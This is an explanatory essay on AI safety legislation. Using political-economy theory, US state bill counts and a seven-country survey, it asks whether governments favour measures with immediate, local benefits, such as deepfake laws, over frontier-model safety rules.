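# Which AI safety policies get adopted: immediate local benefits against shared or distant ones

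## What the claim says and why it might be true

AI safety policy covers the laws, standards and international agreements that governments use to try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. One claim about AI legislation is that governments adopt measures with immediate, local benefits much more readily than measures whose benefits are global or decades away. A law against sexual deepfakes, for example, protects a particular person within days of her complaint. A safety standard for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, lowers the risk of a disaster that may never happen and that would cross borders if it did.

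Two bills in the US Congress fit the claim well. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, first introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024 (The 19th, 2025). The Act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires social media sites to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's notice (Senate Commerce Committee, *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*). The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025. President Trump signed it on 19 May, about eleven months after it was first introduced (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signed S. 146 into Law*, 2025).

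On 29 September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, again a Republican and a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. In mid-2026 the bill tracker LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action.

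The contrast is a little less clear than it looks, because the deepfake bill also stalled once. House leaders did not bring it to the floor in 2024, and Deseret News (2025) gave much of the credit for the turnaround to the president, who pushed for the bill after Melania Trump had made it a focus of her own campaign. Elliston Berry, a 15-year-old victim of deepfake abuse, also campaigned for it and came to the White House. It is hard to imagine a comparable advocate for a bill about testing models at the Department of Energy.

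### Five dimensions

"Immediate and local" combines five questions about a policy's benefits and burdens. The first is who gains. A concentrated benefit goes to a small or identifiable group whose members notice it, while a diffuse benefit is spread so widely that each person's share is small or hard to see. The second is when the gain comes. A long-horizon benefit arrives years after somebody has borne the burden, or consists of avoiding a harm. The other three are whether the gain falls inside the territory of the government that legislates, who bears the burden, and whether the benefit depends on other governments acting too.

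| Dimension | TAKE IT DOWN Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Victims of intimate image abuse | The public at large |
| When | Within days of a complaint | Years ahead, or never visibly |
| Where | Mostly at home | At home and abroad |
| Who pays | Online platforms | A few AI developers |
| Depends on other governments | Little | Partly, since developers elsewhere could build the same systems |

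The two bills differ in four rows and roughly agree in the row on who pays, so comparing them cannot show which of the four differences mattered. In other policies, the dimensions do not all vary together. *Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014), a paper on long-term policymaking, gives the example of early education for deprived children, where the beneficiaries are identifiable from the start but much of the gain in health and earnings takes decades to appear.

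Electricity prices are the reverse case. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would direct the federal energy regulator to protect customers from the power costs of data centres. Those customers are a very diffuse group, but they would benefit close to home and fairly soon. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November 2026 to advance the bill, with amendments and a final vote still to come. The bill would also rewrite federal permitting rules, so the vote is at best a rough signal of support for protecting customers, but it is a reason to suspect that when and where a benefit arrives may matter more than who receives it.

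### Four stages of adoption

Adoption is the process by which a proposed measure becomes a binding rule, and it has four stages. A legislator introduces the measure, the legislature and the executive enact it, its duties come into force, and later governments keep it, repeal it, delay it or cut it back. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was introduced in June 2024 and enacted on 19 May 2025. According to IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, its removal duties start one year after enactment, which is 19 May 2026.

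Whether a bill is recorded as a success can depend on whether one counts committee votes or enacted laws. Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it cleared a House committee without dissent. It then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

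The last stage is harder for long-horizon measures. A deepfake law starts to help victims in its first week in force, and even if a legislature repeals it five years later, it has helped victims during those years. A standard meant to prevent a catastrophe in 2045 has to survive every legislature until then. Boston points out that even the most far-sighted leaders cannot bind their successors. In a federation, state laws also face the threat of preemption, in which a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same matter.

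### Olson on large groups

The standard reason to expect policies with shared benefits to be adopted less often comes from the American economist Mancur Olson. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) disputed the assumption that people with a common interest will act together to further it. Olson studied collective goods, which benefit every member of a group once anyone has provided them. A member who works for such a good receives only a fraction of the benefit that work produces, but can also free ride, enjoying the benefit while others do the work. Each member therefore stops contributing too early or never starts. The fraction shrinks as the group grows, so Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". He thought this held even when everyone in the group agreed on the goal and the method.

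Suppose a good is worth V to the whole group and costs C, and one member receives a share F of that value. That member gains from paying the entire cost alone if F × V is greater than C. Someone in a group of four may well meet this condition, but almost nobody in a group of millions does, so the good appears only if someone can compel contributions or offer contributors a private reward, which Olson called a selective incentive. Small groups therefore have an advantage that doesn't depend on the merit of their cause.

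Olson listed taxpayers, consumers and the "multitudes with an interest in peace" among the groups without an effective lobby. The people whom a frontier safety standard would protect are a natural addition. His argument also allows for a public that favours a policy and still does not get it, because answering a pollster takes almost no effort and organising takes a great deal. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and reports that Congress in December still had no clear consensus on which ideas could go into a law. Olson's argument would lead us to expect this, but a divided government and the usual slowness of Congress would produce the same result.

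In a 1971 appendix, Olson argued that a government has reason to ignore benefits that spill over its borders, and so supplies too little of anything that mostly helps foreigners. This supports the claim about local benefits, but his second point counts against it. If a measure helps only a minority and everyone pays for it through taxes, it creates more losers than winners, and a majority may vote it down even when the total gain exceeds the total cost. Concentrated benefits, which help a group organise, therefore hurt it in a straight vote. The TAKE IT DOWN Act avoided this problem because its main running cost fell on platforms rather than taxpayers.

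Esteban and Ray (2001) make the most serious formal challenge to Olson in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*. They accept that each member of a larger group does less, but deny that this must make the group as a whole weaker. In their model, several groups compete for a prize, and each further unit of effort burdens a person more than the last. Suppose the burden is the square of the effort. One person who supplies ten units bears a burden of 100, whereas ten people who supply one unit each bear a total of 10. When the burden rises at least this steeply, the larger group is more likely to win however the prize is divided. When it rises more gently, the larger group is still more likely to win if enough of the prize is public, meaning that one member can enjoy it without leaving less for the others.

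Safety from an AI catastrophe is about as public as a prize can be, so on this model the general public should do rather well. But Esteban and Ray note that contributing more gets harder quickly for people who give time, and much more slowly for those who give money and can borrow it, which favours rich, narrow lobbies. The model also assumes that the first small contribution takes almost no effort. That is plausible for a parent who already knows what a deepfake is, but probably not for someone who would first have to learn what a frontier model is, and who may therefore never contribute.

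### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Olson says little about measures that impose their costs on a few. James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, sorted policies by whether their costs fall on a few people or many, and whether their benefits do. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he first explored the idea in *Political Organizations* and developed it more fully in the closing chapter of a 1980 volume on regulatory agencies. The usual names for his four categories appear in Stanford GSB's teaching notes, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001). Most of the older examples below come from *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980), a Swedish assessment of the scheme. The AI examples draw on proposals before Congress and on the White House's legislative framework of March 2026.

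| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest-group politics. Older example: employers against unions over unfair labour practices. AI example: rules on the use of copyrighted work to train models | Entrepreneurial politics. Older example: car safety laws. AI example: mandatory testing of frontier models |
| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics. Older example: a subsidy for one product. AI example: a freeze on state AI laws | Majoritarian politics. Older example: social security. AI example: AI education at public expense |

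The style of conflict differs between cells. In client politics, a small group pursues a large gain at a cost that nobody else notices, and prefers to do so quietly. The economist Vilfredo Pareto, whom Esteban and Ray quote, imagined a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives the thousand francs to one person. That person will work hard for the measure, and the others will hardly resist it. Conflict is more visible in interest-group politics, because two organised sides keep renegotiating and neither wins permanently. Gustavsson sees little reason for a fight to start when costs and benefits are both diffuse.

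Frontier safety belongs in Wilson's entrepreneurial cell. The companies that face the cost know it and are organised, while the beneficiaries are unorganised and unaware of what they stand to gain. Such laws still pass, which is where Wilson departs from the gloomier reading of Olson. Congress, for example, adopted car safety laws in the 1960s over the objections of well-organised business groups. These laws need a policy entrepreneur, a legislator, official or group that spends its own effort or money on behalf of people who are not organised. Politicians gain publicity from the role, and they tend to build the campaign around an evil with a recognisable culprit. Compromise is difficult in such campaigns because it would weaken the moral appeal that holds the support together.

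Wilson also distinguished new policies from amendments to old ones. An important new policy usually follows a dramatic event, unusual leadership or a shift in opinion. Later amendments depend more on who gains and who loses, and on how far the original law settled the argument over principle. If he was right, a law with diffuse benefits is most at risk after it passes, when the drama has faded but companies are still paying for it.

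Gustavsson objected that Wilson never specified the baseline for measuring costs and benefits. For example, a freeze on state AI laws gives developers a valuable exemption compared with the laws already in force, but nothing compared with having no AI law at all. Wilson's typology also records where a cost falls but not how large it is. It puts the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the interest-group cell, with identifiable victims on one side and platforms on the other, although the House vote of 409 to 2 does not look much like a struggle between organised rivals.

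### Jacobs on the long term

The political scientist Alan Jacobs paid more attention to time than Olson or Wilson did. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), he asked when elected governments accept a loss now for a larger social gain later, and tested his answer on the history of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. In *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* (2016), he found that research on public policy still dealt almost entirely with who gets what and paid little explicit attention to when they get it.

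His answer, as Boston sets it out, has three conditions. First, the government must have some electoral safety, because voters have little attention to spare and a burden that an opponent can point to today may outweigh a larger benefit that nobody notices. Second, political elites must broadly agree that the policy will bring long-term benefits and is unlikely to fail. Third, the organised groups that bear the burden must find the investment acceptable compared with their other options. They will normally prefer to shift the burden onto somebody else or block the measure if they can.

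Pensions are a comparatively easy case for long-term policy. Demographers can count the people who will retire in twenty years, because those people are already alive, and contributors expect to draw the benefit. Britain's pension reform can also pay off without a matching reform in Germany. Frontier AI is a harder case in each of these respects. Elites also disagree about the returns. AP quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares the race to superintelligence to Russian roulette, and describes a president who has bristled at anything that might slow the industry. AI companies can also lobby for federal preemption of safety rules, which is an attractive alternative to paying for them. Jacobs set out to explain why some governments invest and others don't, so his theory does not imply that long-term AI policy must fail, but the conditions for success look poor.

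### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a country can adopt a safety measure that costs 10 now and yields a benefit worth 100 in twenty years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the benefit is worth 100/1.05²⁰ today, or about 38. If the measure has a 50% chance of working, the expected benefit falls to about 19. If three quarters of the benefit also goes to other countries, the country's own share is about 4.7. That is less than the measure's cost, so a government that cares only about its own citizens turns it down.

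The three theories apply to different parts of this calculation. Jacobs's electoral condition concerns the step from 100 to 38, although a politician who looks no further than the next election would count close to zero instead of 38. His condition about agreed returns concerns the halving from 38 to 19. Olson's argument concerns the last step, and his formula leads to the same result, since C/V is 10/18.8, or 0.53, and the country's share of 0.25 is well below that. Wilson's typology partly concerns that step too, because it covers how widely a benefit spreads, but its main contribution concerns the cost. If the cost of 10 falls on five companies, each loses 2 and notices the loss, while the national gain of 4.7 may be spread over a hundred million people. Jacobs's third condition, on organised groups, also concerns the cost.

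Each step multiplies the last, so their order doesn't affect the result, but removing them one at a time shows how much each matters. Without discounting, the country values the benefit at 12.5, which exceeds the cost of 10, so it goes ahead. Without sharing, it values the benefit at 18.8 and also goes ahead. If only the uncertainty about delivery were removed, the figure would be 9.4, just short of the cost. The ranking of these effects would change with other numbers, and why voters discount future benefits is a question for survey experiments. If four such countries each paid 10 for a measure of this kind and shared all the benefits equally, each would value its share at 18.8 and come out ahead, but none would go ahead alone. International agreements exist to solve this strategic problem.

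### Predictions, and the rival explanation from low cost

In its simplest form, the claim predicts that bills with immediate, local benefits will become law more often than bills with shared or distant ones, and that later governments will leave those laws alone more often. Similar rates for both kinds would count against the claim. The federal FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier model safety, shows the pattern on a small scale. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, but would spare state rules that protect minors, according to Broadband Breakfast. However, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two authors was reworking it so that stricter state laws would survive.

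The theories also make more specific predictions. If Olson is right, diffuse measures fail because their supporters are unorganised, not because they lack support, so polls should show no large difference in support between diffuse and concentrated measures. He would be wrong on this point if the public simply did not want frontier regulation. Wilson's theory predicts that diffuse measures pass in bursts, after a shock and with a committed sponsor, and are then weakened. Diffuse measures that passed quietly, or that amendments left intact, would be evidence against it. The push in late 2026 for tighter limits on exports of AI chips to China looks like one of his bursts. Its benefit to national security is diffuse and its cost falls heavily on one company, Nvidia, yet Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House backed adding limits to the annual defence bill after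 a scandal at the company. Jacobs's theory predicts that long-horizon measures pass where governments are electorally safe, experts agree and industry has no better option. A series of such laws passed by governments in tight races, despite disagreement among experts, would be evidence against it.

The measures that pass may instead be the ones that place little burden on companies. For a large platform, taking down an image after a complaint is a much smaller burden than submitting its most valuable product to federal testing under threat of fines of $1 million a day. Perhaps companies let the deepfake bill through because it was easy to comply with, regardless of how immediate or local its benefits were. The two explanations are easy to confuse because measures with immediate, local benefits are often easy to comply with for the firms best able to fight them.

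The cost and nearness explanations predict different outcomes when a measure with diffuse benefits is cheap or one with concentrated benefits is expensive. A duty to publish a safety plan is an example of the first. An example of the second is a rule that keeps children off companion chatbots, which sustain a human-like relationship with their users and may earn much of their revenue from young people. If cost is what matters, the safety plan should pass and the chatbot rule should fail, while if nearness matters, the reverse should happen. Utah's HB 286 counts against the cost explanation, because it failed even though it mainly asked the largest developers for documents and incident reports. It even included a child protection plan. But a single bill, and one that drew a letter from the White House, proves little about bills in general.

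Sponsors can also change a bill's cost. If a frontier AI bill is in trouble, its sponsor can remove expensive duties until it passes, so a list of enacted laws will make measures with diffuse benefits look cheaper and more successful than they were when introduced. A fair test has to compare what each bill required when it was introduced with what it still required when it was signed.

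## What counts of US state bills show, 2023 to 2026

US state legislatures offer the largest test of the claim, because they have passed hundreds of AI laws while Congress has passed very few. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, an annual review by a firm that tracks legislation for its clients, gives totals of 634 AI bills and 99 new laws for 2024, and 1,208 bills and 144 laws for 2025. The number of laws rose by almost half, but the share of bills that passed fell from about 16% to 12%. Neither rate is unusual, since the average for state bills on all subjects is under 15%, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025).

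US states passed 65 technology laws of every kind in 2023 and more than 200 in 2024, according to *State lawmakers pass more than 200 tech policy laws in 2024*, from NYU's Center on Technology Policy. The Center also widened its count from six policy areas to eight in 2024. The total reached 345 in 2025, of which 159 concerned AI (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, *State Technology Policy Report 2025*). States enacted another 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). The Center does not count a full year until December.

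### Pass rates by subject

Calculating a pass rate requires the number of bills and the number of laws on a subject, and trackers seldom publish both together. For 2025, a rate can be calculated from the laws in MultiState's year-end review and the bills in an October article by MultiState (2025). For companion chatbots, Brennen gives both numbers for the first half of 2026.

| Kind of bill | Period | Bills | Laws | Pass rate | Source |
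|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 2025 | 320 | 67 | 21% | MultiState |
| Frontier safety | 2025 | About 12 | 2 | 17% | MultiState |
| Companion chatbots | To 1 July 2026 | Over 100 | 14 | Under 14% | Brennen |
| Broad consumer protection | 2025 | 33 | 0 | 0% | MultiState |
| All AI bills | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% | MultiState |

Frontier safety bills were only slightly less likely to pass than deepfake bills, and no less likely than chatbot bills. If the dozen frontier bills had passed at the deepfake rate, there would have been two or three laws instead of two. But legislators introduced about 27 deepfake bills for every frontier bill. Almost all of the 2025 gap between the numbers of deepfake and frontier laws therefore arose at the first stage of adoption, when bills are introduced.

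Olson's argument can explain this, because people who are not organised have nobody to ask a legislator for a bill. Deepfake bills may also be easier to draft, since they may only have to add an offence to an existing criminal code, whereas a frontier bill has to define a frontier model. Legislators may also avoid introducing frontier bills in states where they would certainly fail, which would inflate the pass rate. They do not always avoid it, though. In Michigan, Republican representative Sarah Lightner introduced a bill that would have required third-party audits of AI developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and it was not among the year's two frontier laws.

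The sample of 12 frontier bills, 2 of which became law, is also very small. One law more or fewer would change the frontier rate to 25% or 8%, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 48%. That interval assumes the bills are independent, but they are not. New York legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers, and MultiState counts such a pair as two bills but one law. California's frontier law, SB 53, was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt, after the governor vetoed his earlier bill in 2024.

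States also copy each other. In 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass a frontier law, which closely follows the California and New York laws, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an article by a startup advocacy group. The three laws are closer to one design adopted three times than to three separate tests of whether states will regulate frontier models. The same goes for the 14 chatbot laws, most of which build on laws that California and New York enacted in 2025. Calculating a 2026 pass rate for frontier bills would also require knowing how many bills similar to Illinois's failed that year.

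Broad consumer protection bills fit the claim least well. They resembled Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which aims to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. The bills' benefits would have been local and fairly immediate, yet none of them passed. One reason may be that people often don't know when an algorithm has turned them down for a job, so the benefit is less concentrated than it looks. But the bills would also have imposed expensive duties on a great many companies, which fits the rival explanation based on cost. Brennen and colleagues add a third reason, the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion policies.

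### Why trackers disagree

A different tracker could have led someone to conclude that the claim was backwards. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brookings Institution's tracker as of 27 June 2025. It counts 53 bills on sexual imagery, covering both non-consensual images of adults and child abuse material. None of them had become law, while six of 13 employment bills had.

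The early date explains little of this. Brookings recorded 22 AI measures of all kinds as passed by 27 June, while the NYU Center counted 121 AI laws by 1 July. The two organisations were evidently counting different things, and Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that trackers use different criteria for what makes a bill "AI-related". MultiState's definition is very broad and includes autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and budget items that promote AI investment. MultiState counted 67 deepfake laws for the year, so the zero in the Brookings data is probably a result of how the tracker counted.

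The Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy non-profit, counts much more narrowly. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies, and about 9% of them passed. They left out changes to criminal law and bills on elections, which probably excluded most deepfake bills. Government use of AI was the largest category, with 14.6% of the bills. High-risk automated decisions made up 11.7%, generative AI 10.9%, employment 9.6% and health 8.8%. AI safety, which covers safety testing and whistleblower protection, made up 5.4%, chatbots 3.8% and frontier models 2.9%.

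Those last shares amount to eight or nine chatbot bills and six or seven frontier bills. In their supplement, Gluck and colleagues list five chatbot bills and two frontier bills that had passed both chambers, although some still awaited a governor's signature. Chatbot bills did better than frontier bills in this count, the opposite of their order in the table above. With so few bills, the order depends on which count is used.

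A later Brookings analysis shows how much the date of a count affects the results. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, sorted 386 bills into three themes, using data to 20 October 2025. States had passed 44 of 114 bills on responsible governance (38.6%), 15.5% of those on transparency and trust, and a smaller share of those on protection of the individual. At first this seems to count against the claim, since protecting individuals is what a measure with concentrated benefits does.

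However, most of the bills were still pending. Of the 114 governance bills, 64 were active, which leaves 50 that legislators had decided, and they had passed 44 of those, or 88%. For transparency, 80% of the bills were active and 15.5% had passed, so legislators had approved about 78% of the ones they had decided. A gap of 23 percentage points shrinks to about 10. Much of the difference between these two themes was in how quickly legislators reached a decision. (Some of the "active" bills may have been dead in all but name.)

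The themes also fit the claim badly. In another article in the series, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) give deepfakes and chatbots as examples of transparency. But protection of the individual includes AI decisions about health care, which set insurers against patients. In Wilson's terms this is interest-group politics, so a low pass rate is not surprising.

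### States regulate their own use of AI first

The success of governance bills reflects states' priorities, not just how the bills were classified. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) describes University of Florida research that found states consistently govern their own use of AI first, then regulate private uses "where harms are easy to see and enforce". About 20% of the AI bills of 2025 concerned how public agencies buy, use and oversee AI.

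The data come from *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), a preliminary, student-led review by the University of Florida's Public Utility Center. It covers 223 bills on public-sector governance, 113 on consumer protection, 91 on transparency and labelling, 72 on child safety, and 64 on biometrics and deepfakes. For each theme, it lists the states that passed the most bills. Adding up those states' laws gives at least 18 on biometrics and deepfakes (28% of the bills), at least 17 on child safety (24%), and at least 25 on governance (11%).

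These counts are minimums, and some fall much further below the true totals than others. The deepfake list includes states that passed only one bill, so it is probably complete or nearly so, while the governance list stops at states that passed four. The evidence for the first half of the Florida finding therefore comes mainly from the number of bills introduced. The evidence for the second half is stronger, because bills on visible harms such as sexual deepfakes have a high pass rate even on a cautious count.

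Governance bills pass even though their benefits are diffuse, which is a problem for a simple version of the claim. Nobody in particular gains when an agency publishes an inventory of its AI tools. But these bills cost companies little, and Denford and colleagues suspect that they pass because they meet little ideological resistance. MultiState found the same preference for cheap measures in its November count of the 2025 laws, where 110 of 136 placed no mandate on private companies that develop or use AI.

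Even the deepfake laws fit this pattern. Most of them punish the person who makes or spreads the image, or let the victim sue, and only a small share require websites to do anything. The most popular kind of AI law therefore has an identifiable victim, an immediate benefit and a burden that falls mainly on offenders, who have no lobby. Bill counts can't show how much of these laws' popularity comes from the nearness of the benefit and how much from the low burden.

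### Which states pass bills

A bill's chances of passing also depend on the state. According to Denford and colleagues, younger, richer and more Democratic states introduce the most AI bills, but bills fail at higher rates in richer and better-educated states. The researchers used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to accompany an outcome. Bills tended not to pass in states with a weak business environment or few highly educated workers, in rich states with a Democratic electorate, and in states where a Democratic governor faced a Republican-leaning electorate.

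The explanations are more speculative. Denford and colleagues suggest that states with few technology firms lack the experts to refine a bill, and that powerful technology companies in rich Democratic states persuade legislators to slow bills down. California and New York are important exceptions to the average pattern, since both are rich and Democratic and they produced the only two frontier laws of 2025.

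The contrast between New York and Texas matters more for comparing subjects. Across the five most common themes in the Florida data, New York legislators considered 76 bills and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter. New York led in bills on governance and transparency, and Texas in bills on child safety and deepfakes. Deepfake and child safety bills may therefore have succeeded partly because they were introduced in a state that passes a larger share of its bills. It would be better to compare subjects within the same state and session, but there are too few frontier bills to do so, only a dozen in nine states.

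### How legislators vote

Two academic studies examine legislators rather than bill totals. Both use data from before states began to debate frontier models, so they can test the claim only indirectly.

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examined 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27, or 15%. The researchers tracked each state year by year and found that it was less likely to adopt AI policy when unemployment or inflation was high. They suggest that legislators feared looking inattentive to jobs, though the study did not test that explanation. States under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt AI policy, but the evidence was weaker.

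The analysis covered more than 1,700 individual votes in 32 roll calls, mostly on final passage. Two coders read each bill and classed it as consumer protection if it protected the public from misuse of AI or promoted equal opportunity. The other bills mostly promoted economic development. Democrats had an estimated 99.8% chance of voting yes on a consumer protection bill, compared with 84% for Republicans. The parties did not differ consistently on the other bills.

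Consumer protection bills were the ones that divided the parties, even though their beneficiaries are easier to identify, such as people whom an insurer might overcharge, so identifiable beneficiaries do not by themselves produce agreement. The division was modest, since most Republicans still voted yes. Bills that reach a final vote nearly always pass, so most of the opposition to AI bills must take effect earlier, in committees or in decisions not to schedule a vote, where roll calls do not record it.

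The other study, *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), combines a survey with four case studies. In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. About 65% of respondents thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government rules to softer oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. The response rate was about 2%, and nobody from California or Texas took part, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

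The case studies are more useful for assessing the claim. In 2019 Illinois passed a bill, with support from both parties, requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. In 2021 a proposed amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires, and a small group of Republicans voted against it. Both measures stood to benefit job applicants in Illinois. The amendment placed a heavier duty on employers, which favours the cost explanation, but it also brought race into the debate, which Jacobson and colleagues found tended to divide legislators by party.

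A 2019 Idaho bill dealt with algorithms that assess whether it is safe to release a defendant before trial. Its beneficiaries were criminal defendants, who have little lobbying power. The legislature passed it unanimously after the sponsor dropped a requirement that the tools be free from bias, leaving only a duty to open them to public inspection. A trade association of bail insurance companies had helped to draft the bill, because those companies lose business when courts release people without bail. An unorganised group can therefore get around Olson's problem if an organised group wants the same law for its own reasons.

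All four cases ended in legislation, so they can show how sponsors held a coalition together but not why other bills failed. Jacobson and colleagues also doubt that the early agreement was very deep. Some Republicans may have accepted a light rule to prevent a stricter one, while some Democrats saw the same rule as a first step towards a stricter one.

### Pressure from Washington

State legislators were also reacting to the federal government. In 2025 some Republican senators tried to impose a moratorium on state AI laws through a budget bill. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban by 99 votes to 1 that July, according to Denford and colleagues. The moratorium would have blocked state AI laws in general, so the vote is weak evidence of which kinds senators preferred. Brennen and colleagues think the campaign for the moratorium prompted several Democratic states to pursue stronger laws, including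 New York's frontier law.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He created a task force to challenge laws that were not "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. He also named several kinds of state law that federal preemption should spare, among them laws on child safety and on data centre infrastructure. The White House followed with a legislative framework in March 2026, after two attempts at preemption in Congress had failed, as Hayden (2026) notes in *Patchwork or Consensus?*

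The exemptions are some evidence for the claim, since a president who opposed state AI regulation still exempted two subjects with immediate, local effects. States then passed many laws in both areas. In the first half of 2026, fourteen states enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products, while only California and New York had done so in 2025. Eight of the fourteen were under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. States also enacted 28 data centre laws.

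It is unclear how much of this the order caused. Brennen believes both subjects would have attracted attention anyway, and he and his colleagues had predicted a focus on AI and children before Trump signed the order. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws, compared with 39 a year earlier. The order may have deterred some states, but ten of those without a new law were still in session, and Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years. Republican states did not show much more deference to the president than Democratic ones. About 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

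Trump's order makes pass rates from 2026 harder to interpret. The White House's preemption plans exempted chatbot bills that protected children, but the White House could actively oppose a frontier bill, as it did Utah's HB 286. If chatbot bills turn out to have passed more often over the full year, their immediate, local benefits will be only one possible reason. Most 2025 sessions ended before Trump signed the order, so the 2025 figures are a better guide to what legislators chose without it.

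## What the public prefers: a seven-country experiment and the polls

Bill counts show what legislators did, but not whether voters wanted it. Governments may neglect shared or distant benefits because the public does too. If so, surveys should find clearly less support for policies with those benefits than for policies with immediate, local ones. If Olson is right, surveys should find little or no difference.

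Ordinary polls are a weak test of what the public prefers, since people will approve of almost any safety policy if the question mentions no drawback. A conjoint experiment is a better test because it makes people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how each feature affects their choices.

### How the seven-country experiment worked

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. A short introduction to each subject gave both benefits and risks. The one on the workplace mentioned economic growth and lost jobs.

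Every proposal had three features: its purpose (to strengthen technological innovation or people's safety against AI harms), who would develop the rules (government authorities or technology firms), and the level at which the rules would apply (national or international). Respondents chose the proposal they preferred from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. Because the features varied at random, safety and innovation proposals were alike on average in every other respect, so if people chose the safety proposals more often, the stated purpose must be the reason.

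The study's main statistic is the marginal mean. For safety, this is the share of safety proposals that respondents chose, averaged over every combination of the other two features. Respondents always picked one of two proposals, so a feature that makes no difference has a marginal mean of 50%. The marginal mean was about 56% for safety and about 44% for innovation. The exact gap in the supplement is 12.5 percentage points.

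The 56% is how often people chose safety proposals across all pairs, not the share of people who prefer safety. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice, and those pairs pull the average towards 50%. Where one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, the figures imply that people chose safety about 61% of the time.

International rules beat national ones by 2.9 points, less than a quarter of the gap for safety. By the same arithmetic, people chose the international proposal about 53% of the time when the other was national. The preference also looks weak. It was 2.8 points stronger in the last of the three subjects each person saw than in the first, even though the order was random. Making a proposal international raised its rating by 0.06 on the seven-point scale.

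### Differences between countries and subjects

The table gives the effect of each feature on the chance that respondents chose a proposal, in percentage points. A negative number in the last column means that respondents preferred national rules.

| Country | Safety over innovation | International over national |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +0.4 (not significant) |
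| South Africa | +14.2 | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3 (not significant) | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 |

The two countries without a preference for international rules are the two leading AI powers, and an agreement on frontier AI would achieve little without them. The American sample was large enough to rule out a preference as strong as Germany's, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.9 to +1.7 points.

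Distrust between the United States and China may be part of the explanation. Li (2026) ran parallel surveys in both countries for *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* and found that respondents in each trusted their own government most on AI governance and the rival government least. An American can therefore want strict rules without wanting China to help write them.

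The preference for international rules also varied by subject, from 5.0 points in warfare to 2.2 in the workplace and 1.6 in policing. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that this is because cross-border effects are most visible in war. If so, people want shared rules where they can see that the danger is shared, which is evidence against the idea that the public doesn't value shared benefits. It would also mean that international rules on frontier AI won't attract much support until people can see their benefits.

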